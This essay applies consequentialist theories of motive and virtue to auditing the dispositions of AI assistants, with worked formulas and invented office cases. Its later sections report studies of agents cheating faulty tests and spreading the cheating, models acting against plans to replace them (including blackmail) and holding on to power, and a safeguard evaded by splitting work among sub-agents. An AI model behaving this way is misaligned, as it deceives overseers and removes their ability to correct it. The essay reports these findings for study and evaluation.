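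Skidmore's own solution is to accept that good motives sometimes produce wrong acts but deny that this makes wrongness trivial. He compares it to a reasonable person's concern for truth. Jack hears that the cathedral burned in 1194, doesn't bother to write it down, and later tells a friend that it was 1195. His belief is false, but we don't blame him for it or conclude that he is indifferent to truth. Derek Parfit called the moral equivalent "blameless wrongdoing". In his example, Clare gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. She acts wrongly by consequentialist standards, but she acts out of a love that belongs to the best set of motives she could have.

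Skidmore's approach seems the most useful for an auditor because it keeps separate evaluations of the motive and the act, while Feldman combines them into one verdict. An auditor needs both evaluations because people harmed by an act will want to know about the act, and anyone deciding whether to retrain the system will want to know about its disposition.

### Testing everything by its consequences

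If we can judge acts and motives directly by their consequences, we can judge anything else that way too. Ord (2008), in *How to be a consequentialist about everything*, calls the view that we should judge everything this way "global consequentialism". McElwee says in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism* that some of its supporters include climates and eye colours, but doubts that the approach works as well for things other than actions. The criterion judges dispositions in the same way, except that it counts fulfilled and thwarted desires instead of happiness.

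In *Global consequentialism*, Greaves (2020) defends global consequentialism against the charge of inconsistency. But she is unsure whether it improves on a more modest approach, which only stresses the importance of evaluating everything by how good its consequences are. The modest approach is enough for the criterion, because an auditor can rank dispositions by their effects without claiming that an AI has a duty to have the best one.

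Adams has a deeper objection to global consequentialism. He says that in anything that counts as a morality, the right motives must be suitably related to the right acts, and he doubts that the most useful motives and acts are related in this way. He doesn't spell out the relation, but Chappell (2020), in *Adams' Critique of Global Consequentialism*, suggests that a person acts for the right reasons when she is moved by what makes the act worth doing. Jack's motives clearly fail this test when he stays at the choir screen.

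Chappell imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless you take a pill that makes you as vicious as he is. A good person would take it, and would then want innocent people to suffer. These new motives are very fortunate, because having them saves the world, but they are also contemptible. Chappell concludes that useful motives differ from fitting ones, and that even consequentialists need an account of both.

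In *Consequentialism and Our Best Selves*, Tucker thinks we can explain the example without a separate notion of fittingness. If the demon demanded that you kill an innocent person, a consequentialist would say that you should, but that the killing would still be terrible because a life would be lost. Similarly, a desire for others to suffer would ruin your friendships and much else, which explains why we recoil from it.

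The criterion can hold whichever of them is right, because it measures results rather than how admirable a motive is. Adams was not inclined to believe that any purely utilitarian theory of the worth of motives is correct. He thought usefulness is a great advantage in a motive but may not settle how morally good it is.

### Driver's virtues and Slote's objection

Julia Driver defines virtue itself by its effects. According to Hartman and Bronson's summary in *Consequentialism and Virtue*, she holds that a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces more good than not, even if it doesn't produce the most good possible. In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), Driver argues against Aristotle's view that a virtuous person must know what she is doing and why it is right. One of her examples is Huckleberry Finn, who helps the runaway slave Jim although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Driver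 counts Huck's sympathy as a virtue.

Driver's account explains some of our mixed feelings about useful but ugly acts. Suppose a sheriff could prevent a riot by handing an innocent vagrant to a mob. If we stipulate that this would do the most good, act consequentialism implies that he should do it. But only a sheriff with bad traits would be capable of it, because a willingness to hand over innocent people generally does great harm. Like Adams, she can say that a bad trait sometimes produces the right act.

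In *Driver's Virtues*, Slote (2004) asks whether a virtue must also have a motivational component. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* illustrates his objection with Huck Finn, whose behaviour seems virtuous if he wants to help his friend Jim, but not if he is protecting Jim to spite his aunt. Slote also objects that Driver's account could count enjoying other people's pain as a virtue if the trait happened to have good effects. Driver accepts that luck can affect morality, but thinks the word "systematically" in her account excludes flukes.

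Ben Bradley gives a stranger example. Lucky is the only malicious person in the world, but he sneezes whenever he tries to insult someone, and birds block his bullets. His malice never hurts anyone, so on Driver's account it isn't a vice. Hartman and Bronson recommend counting what a trait would do in situations close to the actual one, such as one where the birds fly somewhere else. An auditor should do the same with an assistant whose bad habits have so far been harmless by chance.

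This deals with luck but not with Huck's spite, which might be reliably useful. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* argues that consequences largely determine which kinds of behaviour a society should encourage, while motives determine whether a particular person has a virtue. It adds that Driver has no consequentialist reason to deny virtue to an unthinking robot, and excludes one only by stipulating that virtues require the ability to form intentions. That is awkward for Driver, but an auditor can judge the robot's dispositions by their effects without deciding whether it has virtues.

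### Which alternatives count?

Bradley's other example, Horribleland, is a place so full of earthquakes and monsters that even the kindest inhabitants cannot bring about more good than harm. If a virtue must bring about more good than harm, nobody there has any virtues, and compassion is as much a vice as cruelty. Bradley therefore compares each trait with its alternatives, as an auditor compares a disposition with a baseline.

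Adams compares a person's motives with those that are causally possible for human beings. Tucker thinks this standard is too demanding, since a motive isn't available to one person just because someone else could have it. On his view, a motive is an alternative for a person only if it is within her psychological control. Sally doesn't want to share her sweets with Charlie Brown, but she could develop that desire by imagining how he feels, so the generous motive is an alternative for her. Once she cares about him a little, she may be able to care more, so the moral demands on her increase as her motives improve.

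Some people may be unable to be better than they are. Tucker imagines that Lucy is cruel and cannot be otherwise. She is then as she ought to be, in the sense that she has no obligation to become someone she can't be. But it would still be better if she were different, and we can blame the circumstances that made her cruel.

If we applied Tucker's test directly to AI assistants, almost any assistant would pass. An assistant may be able to reconsider a plan within a conversation, as Sally can, but it usually can't change the training that gave it its habits. The assistant that grabs meeting rooms might have no better disposition within its control, in which case we would have to say that it was as it ought to be. That may be a fair answer to someone who wants to blame the software, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to install it.

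Developers have many more alternatives. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic's Claude models use the principles in their constitution to criticise and revise their own responses during training. A developer who changes the principles can therefore hope to change the model's dispositions. An auditor should compare a system's dispositions with those that its developers could have trained using known methods, at a reasonable cost and without making the system much worse at its job. This comparison excludes imaginary systems with perfect judgement, just as Adams excludes motives that no human being could have. It also gives Tucker's point about Lucy a practical use, because the circumstances that made an AI what it is include decisions by people who could have decided differently.

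### An honest answer that does harm

Suppose the office assistant also answers enquiries at reception. When visitors ask whether someone is in, it tells them, unless that person has asked it not to. It never says anything it believes to be false.

Anthropic wants Claude to be nearly as strict. In a passage of the constitution that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the company says Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a gift it dislikes. Honesty is not one of the constitution's absolute limits, but Anthropic wants it to be almost one. This is an exception to the general approach of Askell and Carlsmith, who mostly want Claude to use its judgement in situations that rules might not anticipate.

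A man asks the assistant whether Nadia, his former wife, is in the building. She is afraid of him and has told the assistant not to tell him where she is. It replies that it can't say. But it answers this question for nearly everyone else, so he guesses that she is upstairs. He waits by the door and follows her to her car, shouting. If the assistant had said she had gone home, he would have left. Assuming the lie would have had no other effects, the assistant did wrong by act-utilitarian standards.

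To judge the assistant's honesty, we have to compare it with something else the developers could have trained, such as an assistant that lies whenever it thinks a lie would do more good than the truth. We also have to compare them over more than one occasion. As Adams points out, a general's bloodthirstiness may sometimes do more good than a kinder motive would, but we still want to call it the worse motive. Suppose, then, that over a year of enquiries in all the offices that use the software, the second assistant decides to lie 200 times. In 20 cases it is right, and each lie prevents 50 units of harm. In the other 180 it has misread the situation, perhaps by sending away a nervous man who was bringing his wife her medicine, and each lie does 10 units of harm. The lies prevent 20 × 50 = 1,000 units of harm and cause 180 × 10 = 1,800, so strict honesty is better by 800, although it fails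 Nadia and 19 others.

The result in this invented example depends heavily on the assistant's judgement. If the lying assistant made 100 mistakes instead of 180, the two dispositions would come out equal, and with fewer than 100 the lying assistant would be ahead. The case for strict honesty could therefore weaken as systems get better at reading people.

But the count so far includes only the effects of particular lies. People who know that an assistant sometimes lies for a good cause have to check what it tells them, even when it is telling the truth. Nadia's former husband might know it too, and then "she has gone home" would not have sent him away. The lie would have worked only because the assistant had a reputation for never lying. That reputation comes from the assistant's disposition to be honest, and its honest reply to him that afternoon may have added nothing to the reputation,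 much as the hour at the choir screen added nothing to Jack's enjoyment of the morning.

The developers might try to train a narrower exception, so that the assistant lied only to people whom staff had named as dangerous. Parfit thought that human love can't be adjusted this finely, since a mother can't suspend it for a moment to help a stranger. Training might shape an AI's dispositions more precisely, and the conflict between good dispositions and good acts would then be smaller for AI than for people. In this case, though, the exception would stop working once dangerous people heard of it, and keeping it secret would mislead everyone else about how far they could trust the assistant.

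More simply, the developers could train the assistant never to tell outsiders who is in the building. Its refusal would then not reveal whether Nadia was there, and she would have been safe without a lie. Visitors would have to phone the person they had come to see, which is slightly less convenient.

An auditor should record the reply to Nadia's former husband as harmful, whatever she concludes about the assistant's values. Whether she also calls it wrong depends on her theory of what makes an act wrong. An act utilitarian would call it wrong. A conscience utilitarian would not if the most useful conscience rules out lying even in cases like this, and Fyfe would not if a person with good desires would also have refused to lie. The auditor can leave that disagreement open because the harm to Nadia is the same on every theory.

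Judging by these figures, the assistant's honesty is a good value, and a bad outcome on one afternoon is no reason to train it away. The assistant's habit of telling most visitors who is in the building is worse than the discreet habit it could have had, and the auditor should rate the assistant lower for that. Blaming it would achieve little if it had no way to acquire a better habit.

The developers were not at fault for making the assistant honest. Whether they were at fault for the reception habit depends on what they could have foreseen. Offices have long had to protect staff from unwelcome visitors, so the developers probably should have foreseen the problem. They would certainly be at fault if they heard what had happened to Nadia and left the habit as it was, since they could easily change it while keeping the assistant honest.

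## What it means for a disposition to tend to help or harm

The case for a strictly honest receptionist rested on a tally of a year's enquiries, in which a few honest answers did harm and most did not. Any judgment by the criterion needs a tally like this, because the criterion concerns what a disposition *tends* to do. Fyfe relies on that word but gives no formula for it. The following one is a reconstruction, which neither he nor Adams wrote:

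T(d) = Σ p(c) [F(c, d) − F(c, d₀)]

Here d is the disposition we are judging and d₀ is the baseline disposition. Each c is a circumstance the AI might meet, and p(c) is its probability. F(c, d) is the extent to which other people's desires come true in that circumstance if the AI has disposition d, with stronger desires counting for more. For each circumstance we take the difference that d makes, multiply it by the probability, and add up the results. If T is positive, the disposition tends to help. (How to measure F is a separate problem, and the figures for it here are invented.)

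Suppose the office assistant cancels any booking that looks abandoned, without asking anyone, and the baseline is an assistant that leaves bookings alone. In 90 per cent of cases the booking really was abandoned and a colleague gains a room, which we can count as +1. In 9.9 per cent somebody still wanted the room and loses her meeting, at −2. In the remaining 0.1 per cent the building manager had booked the room to keep people out while an electrician worked on exposed wiring. Somebody walks in and is badly hurt, at −1,000. Then

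T = 0.90 × 1 + 0.099 × (−2) + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 0.90 − 0.198 − 1.00 ≈ −0.30.

Without the electrician the total would be about +0.70, so the verdict depends on something that happens once in a thousand cancellations. A tester who ran 100 random trials would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, since 0.999^100 is about 0.905. She would need about 3,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. She still wouldn't know the sign of T, because T would be zero if the accident happened seven times in 10,000 cancellations instead of ten, and it takes tens of thousands of trials to tell those rates apart. She would do better to ask the building manager what people book rooms for, and then look up how often electricians come.

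The circumstances in the formula should include only what is settled before the disposition has any effect. If staff learn about the assistant's habit and start writing "do not cancel" on every booking, that change results from the habit and belongs in F.

T is an average per occasion, not a total. Hartman and Bronson explain why this matters with an example from Ben Bradley. If people joke far more often than they act justly, wit might do more good in total than justice, but it would be odd to conclude that wit is the better virtue. The average is suitable for comparing two dispositions, but someone deciding which bad habit to fix first also needs the total, because a small average loss over a million cancellations a year may matter more than a large average loss over two.

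### The choice of baseline

The assistant scored −0.30 against one that leaves bookings alone. If the developers could also have trained it to ask first, and asking would free most of the abandoned rooms without any accidents, that version might score +0.72 against leaving bookings alone. The cancelling assistant would then score −0.30 − 0.72 = −1.02 against the version that asks. But if the office's old software cancelled bookings almost at random and scored −2, the new assistant would score 1.70 higher than the old software, and its vendor could truthfully advertise it as an improvement.

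Asking first, leaving bookings alone, cancelling without asking, and the old software rank in the same order whichever one we use as the baseline, because the terms for d₀ cancel out when we subtract one disposition's T from another's. The baseline matters only when someone calls a disposition good or bad outright, and anyone who does so should say what she compared it with. If the standard is what the developers could have trained at a reasonable cost, the baseline here is asking first, and the cancelling assistant fails by a wide margin.

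### Actual and imagined circumstances

According to Hartman and Bronson, Driver counts only a disposition's actual effects in a given context, so aggression might have been a virtue in ancient times without being one now. On this view, in an office where nobody walks in on the electrician, the cancelling assistant has done good on balance. If each office cancels 100 bookings a year, about nine offices in ten will see no accident that year, and all of them could honestly recommend the software. T is negative for those offices too, because the formula counts how likely each outcome was, whether or not it happened.

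Fyfe is wary of imagined cases for a different reason. In *Kmeson's 2nd Question* he points out that people acquire their desires in the real world and carry them into any story a philosopher invents, so we should judge those desires by their real effects. The formula gives much the same result, because an imagined disaster hardly affects T if it is improbable enough.

With AI, though, we should hesitate to dismiss a circumstance as contrived. A system that handles a million requests a day will encounter a one-in-a-million case about once a day. People also create unlikely circumstances on purpose. A prankster who knows that the assistant cancels whatever looks abandoned can make a rival's bookings look abandoned, so a case that would hardly ever arise by chance may arise every week.

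### One holder or everyone

Whether a habit does harm can depend on how many assistants have it. Imagine an office with ten managers, where two rooms usually stand empty in the busiest hour. One manager's assistant holds a spare room for that hour in case a meeting overruns. This saves her a meeting on three days out of ten, a gain of 0.3 meetings a day, and deprives nobody of a room. If all ten managers had the assistant, they would save three meetings a day between them, but eight of the ten spare rooms would be rooms that colleagues wanted. The net effect would be a loss of five meetings a day, or 0.5 for each assistant. Even the third assistant would do more harm than good, because only two rooms usually stand empty.

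The phrase "tends to" is ambiguous between these figures, as Shaun, a reader of Fyfe's blog Atheist Ethicist, noted in a comment on *A Desire to Thwart the Desires of a Minority* (2016). He and others had understood it to mean that a desire currently fulfils more desires than it thwarts. Fyfe seemed to mean that there would be more fulfilment if everyone had the desire than if everyone lacked it. Shaun suggested that Fyfe drop "tends to" and describe what a desire would do "if universalized".

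People can normally only imagine this, since one person's choice about her own character doesn't settle everyone else's, but imagining it can still be useful. Jamieson (2007), in *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists*, argues that in collective problems such as global environmental change, the best results come from people whose behaviour doesn't depend on what others do. If each person held back only when the rest did, perhaps nobody would.

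For AI the exercise is much closer to a forecast. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. A developer who trains a model to hold spare rooms gives the habit to every office that installs it, and should expect something like the −0.5. A manager deciding whether to switch the assistant on should instead look at the effect of one more holder in her building. "Everyone" is also an exaggeration, since other companies' models will have other habits and operators can change a model's behaviour with instructions, so the auditor needs a realistic estimate of how many copies will work in the same place.

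Copies also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. If ten copies of one assistant misread the calendar on the morning the clocks change, ten people need another room at once and most will not find one. Finding a room would be easier if ten different assistants had each misread the calendar on a different day. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors that are acceptable in isolation can compound in networks of agents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that got past safeguards by splitting its campaign among several sub-agents. Testing any one sub-agent on its part of the work might have revealed very little.

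### Agents that copy one another

What a copy does may also depend on what it sees other copies do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, investigated this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where an agent is one session in which a model submitted work. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, in which one expected answer was wrong, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task as specified. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore cheated.

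Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of everyone's previous submission. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if its code passed the visible tests. 94 per cent of agents with an accepted cheat in their record cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record contained only honest work.

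As a rough calculation, suppose each agent in a team of sixteen cheats at these rates, 4 per cent of the time until it sees an accepted cheat and 94 per cent after that. The chance that at least one of an agent's fifteen teammates cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.96¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. The expected share of agents cheating in the second round is then 0.46 × 0.94 + 0.54 × 0.04, or about 45 per cent. Testing the agents one at a time would have led us to predict 4 per cent. Vaid's teams started much higher, with 33 per cent cheating in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause seems to have been a sentence telling them that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents got the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated.

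Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the reviewed cheats then cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat serves as both permission and a demonstration, and that a rejected cheat still demonstrates the method. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In one experiment, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 out of 84 to 18. In another, where the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning.

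Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. It was 44 per cent among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, though, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

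The model's weights were the same throughout, and so was its disposition to copy accepted work. Its teammates put it in circumstances where this disposition led to cheating. To apply the formula to such a team, we have to let c describe how the whole team starts out and F include everything that follows. The probabilities of different starting points are mostly guesswork at present. Anthropic says it is still very uncertain about what interaction between agents will look like at scale.

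Vaid's experiments are good evidence that tests on single agents can badly underestimate bad behaviour in groups. They are weaker evidence about how much harm results, because Vaid counted cheats, planted the first one in most experiments, and used only programming problems with a faulty test. According to Import AI (2026), Google DeepMind saw cheating arise and spread without a planted cheater among 100 agents working on open problems, though other agents reported the cheating. Not all models behave like this. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival in another study, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

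### How power changes the result

Suppose an assistant overrides staff whenever it is confident that they are mistaken, and it is right 95 per cent of the time. If it can only move meetings, a correct override scores +1 and a wrong one scores only −2, because the colleague affected can move her meeting back. The average is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = +0.85. If the assistant had more power and its good and bad effects both grew tenfold, the average would be +8.5. So an increase in power does not by itself make a good disposition bad.

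A disposition that helps on average can become harmful when people lose the ability to correct mistakes. Suppose an assistant that is right 95% of the time is put in charge of the payroll and the door locks, and nobody can overrule it. Being right might then be worth +10 and being wrong −300, because an employee who is wrongly locked out and unpaid cannot easily reverse the mistake. The average becomes 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, although the assistant is as confident and accurate as before.

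Calder (2007), in *Against Consequentialist Theories of Virtue and Vice*, objects that theories such as Driver's can turn benevolence into a vice, as in the Horribleland example. This dependence on circumstances is useful in an audit because it gives the auditor a reason to state which powers she assumed the AI has. For example, if she approves an assistant that reschedules meetings, her approval should lapse when someone gives it access to the payroll system.

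### Virtuous and subordinate models

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested how dispositions that seem admirable in an ordinary assistant might turn out in a very powerful one. They wrote three constitutions for training models. Under the virtuous constitution, based on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a model should care about truth and justice, judge instructions for itself, and find its good in reasoning well. Under the subordinate constitution, based on Aristotle's notorious account of natural slaves in the *Politics*, a model should let humans set ultimate goals and carry them out competently. Under the generic constitution, a model should give helpful and harmless answers.

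The researchers trained three models of different sizes (Mistral-7B, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral-Large) on each constitution, using a version of Anthropic's method of criticising and revising answers.

They measured ordinary safety with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests on topics such as weapons, cybercrime and misinformation, and with ten scenarios they wrote in which an employer orders the model to do something harmful. In one, a drug company's assistant is told to authorise a shipment after the chief medical officer has warned that about three per cent of patients may have a serious reaction.

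Researchers also tested for attitudes and behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system. They asked the models whether they would endorse each of 779 statements about topics such as gaining power, avoiding human monitoring and improving themselves. In another test, a model learned from an email inbox that its organisation planned to replace it, restrict it or change its goals, and the researchers recorded how often it acted against the plan.

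On Mistral-7B, after training that included examples of both kinds, the virtuous model gave the risky answer to 53.5 per cent of the statements, the generic model to 37.1 per cent and the subordinate model to 15.4 per cent. On HarmBench the order was reversed, and the virtuous model gave harmful responses to 9.6 per cent of requests, the generic model to 15.8 per cent and the subordinate model to 22.5 per cent. The researchers also trained a generic model further. A thousand virtuous examples raised its rate of risky answers from 32.3 to 52.9 per cent, while a thousand subordinate examples lowered it to 14.6 per cent. When they classified the answers by a different method, the virtuous examples produced a smaller rise, from 45.8 to 54.8 per cent.

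Del Pinal and colleagues compared the virtuous and subordinate versions of each of the two larger models with a version they had trained only to be helpful. The figures are percentages, and the Qwen figures come from the versions with the most training.

| Test | Qwen: helpful only | Qwen: virtuous | Qwen: subordinate | Mistral-Large: helpful only | Mistral-Large: virtuous | Mistral-Large: subordinate |
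|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the risky answer to a statement | 49.8 | 49.7 | 29.1 | 60.3 | 51.1 | 35.6 |
| Acted against a decision about itself | 54.3 | 51.2 | 29.3 | 51.6 | 42.5 | 20.2 |
| Complied with a HarmBench request | 11.1 | 9.3 | 15.4 | 35.0 | 14.0 | 20.7 |
| Authorised a harmful act for an employer | 17.5 | 8.5 | 63.0 | 78.2 | 63.3 | 82.9 |

The virtuous models did better than the subordinate ones on ordinary safety and worse on the tests of dangerous behaviour. They were far from perfect even on ordinary safety. The virtuous Qwen model authorised the drug shipment in 48 per cent of runs, compared with 85 per cent for the subordinate one.

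Whether virtue training makes a model riskier depends on the baseline. The virtuous models were riskier than the subordinate ones and, on Mistral-7B, than the generic ones. They were no riskier than the helpful-only models on either test in the table, and on Mistral-Large they were safer. They were riskier than the helpful-only models only in a separate test on Qwen, in which a user pressed the model over several turns to give up some power or resource. On a 1-to-10 scale of how firmly the model held on, the virtuous model averaged 5.95, the helpful-only model 4.83 and the subordinate model 3.85.

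The scoring probably exaggerates the danger. It counted a model as acting against a decision whether the model asked its employer to reconsider or resorted to blackmail, and it counted a wish to be more creative as a risky attitude. The virtuous constitution also contains principles about resisting outside pressure, so its wording explains some of the result. To check this, the researchers tested Qwen with one-line instructions such as "Be virtuous." The virtuous model then acted against 43.7 per cent of decisions, less than the 51.2 per cent under the full constitution but still well above the subordinate model's 29.3 per cent.

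None of these models had real power, and the researchers measured what the models said and did in invented scenarios, not any effects on people. They acknowledge that their measure of risk does not show an AI's ultimate goals or how it would treat people. A powerful AI with the virtuous disposition might let humanity flourish, but we would not fully control whether it did.

To choose between the two dispositions using the formula, we would also need to know how common each situation is and how much harm each kind of act does. In the Qwen results, the virtuous model authorised harmful acts 54.5 percentage points less often than the subordinate model, but acted against decisions about itself 21.9 points more often. If both situations were equally common, the subordinate disposition would be better only if acting against a decision did about two and a half times as much harm, on average, as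 authorising a harmful act. This is very unlikely for an assistant that books rooms, since an objection by email does almost no harm and is sometimes right. For a system that ran a power grid and could prevent its own shutdown, one successful refusal might do more harm than thousands of bad authorisations. The subordinate disposition could then be better, provided that the people giving the orders did not want to do something terrible with the grid.

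## Measuring the effect on other people's ability to reach their goals

The formula for T depends on F, the extent to which other people's desires come true, and every value of F so far has been made up. To measure F, an auditor has to decide whether to count the goals people have or the goals they might have.

People's actual goals are hard to measure against, even though they seem the obvious choice for a criterion about people's desires. Colleagues change their minds, keep some plans to themselves, and don't know in March which rooms they will want in June. A developer also has to judge the assistant before any office uses it, without having met the people who work there.

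To count possible goals, the auditor lists the outcomes that somebody in the office might want and works out how many of them each person could bring about. She needs to know how the building works but not what anyone is planning. This helps with the colleague who has given up asking for rooms. Her behaviour no longer shows that she wants one, but the count still includes her loss, because she couldn't get a room if she tried.

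The two counts can rank assistants differently. Suppose one of eight rooms has a screen. One assistant takes that room every morning. Another takes three plain rooms, leaving four plain rooms and the one with the screen. A colleague wants the screen on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth she wants a particular plain room, each of the seven equally often. She gets what she wants on 10 per cent of days with the first assistant and on about 96 per cent with the second (0.9 + 0.1 × 4/7), but the first leaves her seven possible goals and the second only five. Counting possible goals is therefore a reasonable substitute when people's wants are varied and hard to predict, but a bad one when everybody wants the same thing.

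### The case against preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong thing to measure. Its subject is what developers should align AI systems with, but most of its objections also apply to an auditor who adds up preferences.

Some researchers think people construct preferences from values, reasons and social norms, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to somebody. People may find two options impossible to compare, and they may prefer different things in different contexts. Their preferences also change, sometimes because they have learned something and sometimes because they have adapted to bad conditions. After that kind of adaptation, it is unclear whether to count their old preferences or their new ones.

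Adding up preferences across people raises further problems. The usual justification is a theorem by John Harsanyi. It assumes that each person's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that the AI's do too, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. With shared beliefs, it follows that the AI must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

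U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people he would be should consider each equally likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's preferences obey the axioms. They also think that any comparison between people needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide.

The preferences that researchers collect may not show how a model affects everyone's goals. If we ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes, and they will outnumber the copyright holders. If most of the people rating a model's outputs are insensitive to some kind of discrimination, training the model on the majority's ratings will make it insensitive too.

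Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that everyone affected has negotiated and agreed on. Self-driving cars, for example, should follow the rules of the road. People in an office might agree that nobody may hold a room for more than a day without a confirmed meeting, and an AI assistant can follow this rule without inferring anyone's preferences.

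If people fail to agree, developers could use the standards that people would have agreed on. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own. Disagreement is more dangerous when a system does serious harm to others, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people would at least negotiate minimal safety standards. They also expect it to be much easier to agree on norms than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

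These are good reasons against building an AI that tries to maximise everyone's preferences, but weaker reasons against judging an AI by its effects on people's goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard by which we judge the results. An assistant that books every room 23 hours ahead and then cancels complies with the one-day rule but still leaves the team without rooms. The team would want to know this before accepting the rule, and could find out by measuring how many of their goals they could still reach. Visitors and future employees can't take part in the negotiation, and we can hardly guess what they would have agreed to without considering what they might want.

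Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) say in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* that a well-aligned agent need not conform to other people's preferences or to social norms, though doing so often helps promote everyone's welfare. For example, a robot chef in a shared kitchen should leave some milk because other students may need it later, even if no rule requires it.

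The objection about comparing people is harder to answer, but negotiation seems well suited to it. The people affected could agree on the weights, and the auditor could then measure the effects.

### Earlier methods

Researchers first approached the problem through side effects. A robot that takes the shortest path across a room may break a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, proposed a way to discourage side effects without listing them. The agent has a main task and a set of other reward functions, which represent tasks it might have had instead. It loses reward when an action changes how well it could do those other tasks. Breaking the vase would ruin any task that needed it, so the penalty encourages the agent to go around it. In simple grid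 worlds, the method reduced side effects even when the researchers chose the other reward functions at random.

The method protects the agent's own abilities, and it protects other people's only if they coincide with the agent's. For example, an office assistant with a master key could let every colleague's badge expire and still open every door itself.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, used other agents' prospects instead. Their agent need not know who else will use the environment. It has a set of possible value functions, each of which gives a number for how well some other agent could expect to do from any given state, and a probability P(V) for each value function V. When it finishes its task, it receives an extra reward based on the state s′ in which it leaves the world. They give three versions of this reward, where s₀ is the initial state:

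| Version | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V) V(s′) |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s′) among value functions with a non-zero probability |
| Penalty only | Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)) |

In one illustration, several agents want to play with a doll, and each has to walk to wherever the last one left it. With the expected-value reward, the agent leaves the doll closer to most of the others. With the worst-case reward, it shortens the longest walk. With the penalty-only reward, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make somebody's walk longer and the reward gives no credit for making other walks shorter.

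The criterion is closest to the expected-value version because it counts both help and harm. An auditor worried mainly about rare disasters, such as the electrician's exposed wiring, might prefer the worst-case version, but she would then have to condemn a disposition for a single terrible possibility, however unlikely.

Alamdari and colleagues also multiplied the extra reward by a "caring coefficient", which determines how much the agent gives up for others. In one experiment, two agents needed the same key to make a box. When the first agent ignored the second, it kept the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the second's by 90, so it was worth returning once the coefficient exceeded 1/90, or about 0.011. At least in this small world, a very slight concern for others was enough to prevent most of the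 harm. When the coefficient exceeded 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which lowered its own score by eight points and raised the second's by the same amount.

Too much concern for one person can hurt another. In a second example, Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks through her garden. An agent that gives her a weight of 1 walks around it, but one that gives her a weight of 10 counts her 20-point loss as 200, so it gives up 50 points to build a fence. Bob then has to take the long way too.

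Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and they don't try to explain how to obtain a realistic distribution of value functions. Their method can also give an agent a reason never to finish its task, because it penalizes the agent for harm to others only when the agent finishes.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens next, and we can compute it without knowing her goals or anyone's value function. It uses the mutual information between her actions A and the later state S:

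I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]

Empowerment is the number of bits by which learning what a person did reduces our uncertainty about what happened. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced the measure in 2005, used the highest value that any way of choosing actions could produce. Yang and colleagues use the value produced by the way the person actually behaves, which they call effective empowerment.

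If a colleague asks for each of four rooms equally often and always gets the one she asks for, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant puts her in the windowless room whatever she asks for, her empowerment is zero. If there are two rooms and she gets the one she asks for nine times out of ten, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

A person's empowerment can differ sharply from the fulfilment of her desires. If an assistant guessed which room she wanted and booked it before she asked, it would fulfil her desire, but her empowerment would be zero because her requests would make no difference. Letting her choose among sixteen colours for the label on her door could give her four bits of empowerment that she doesn't care about.

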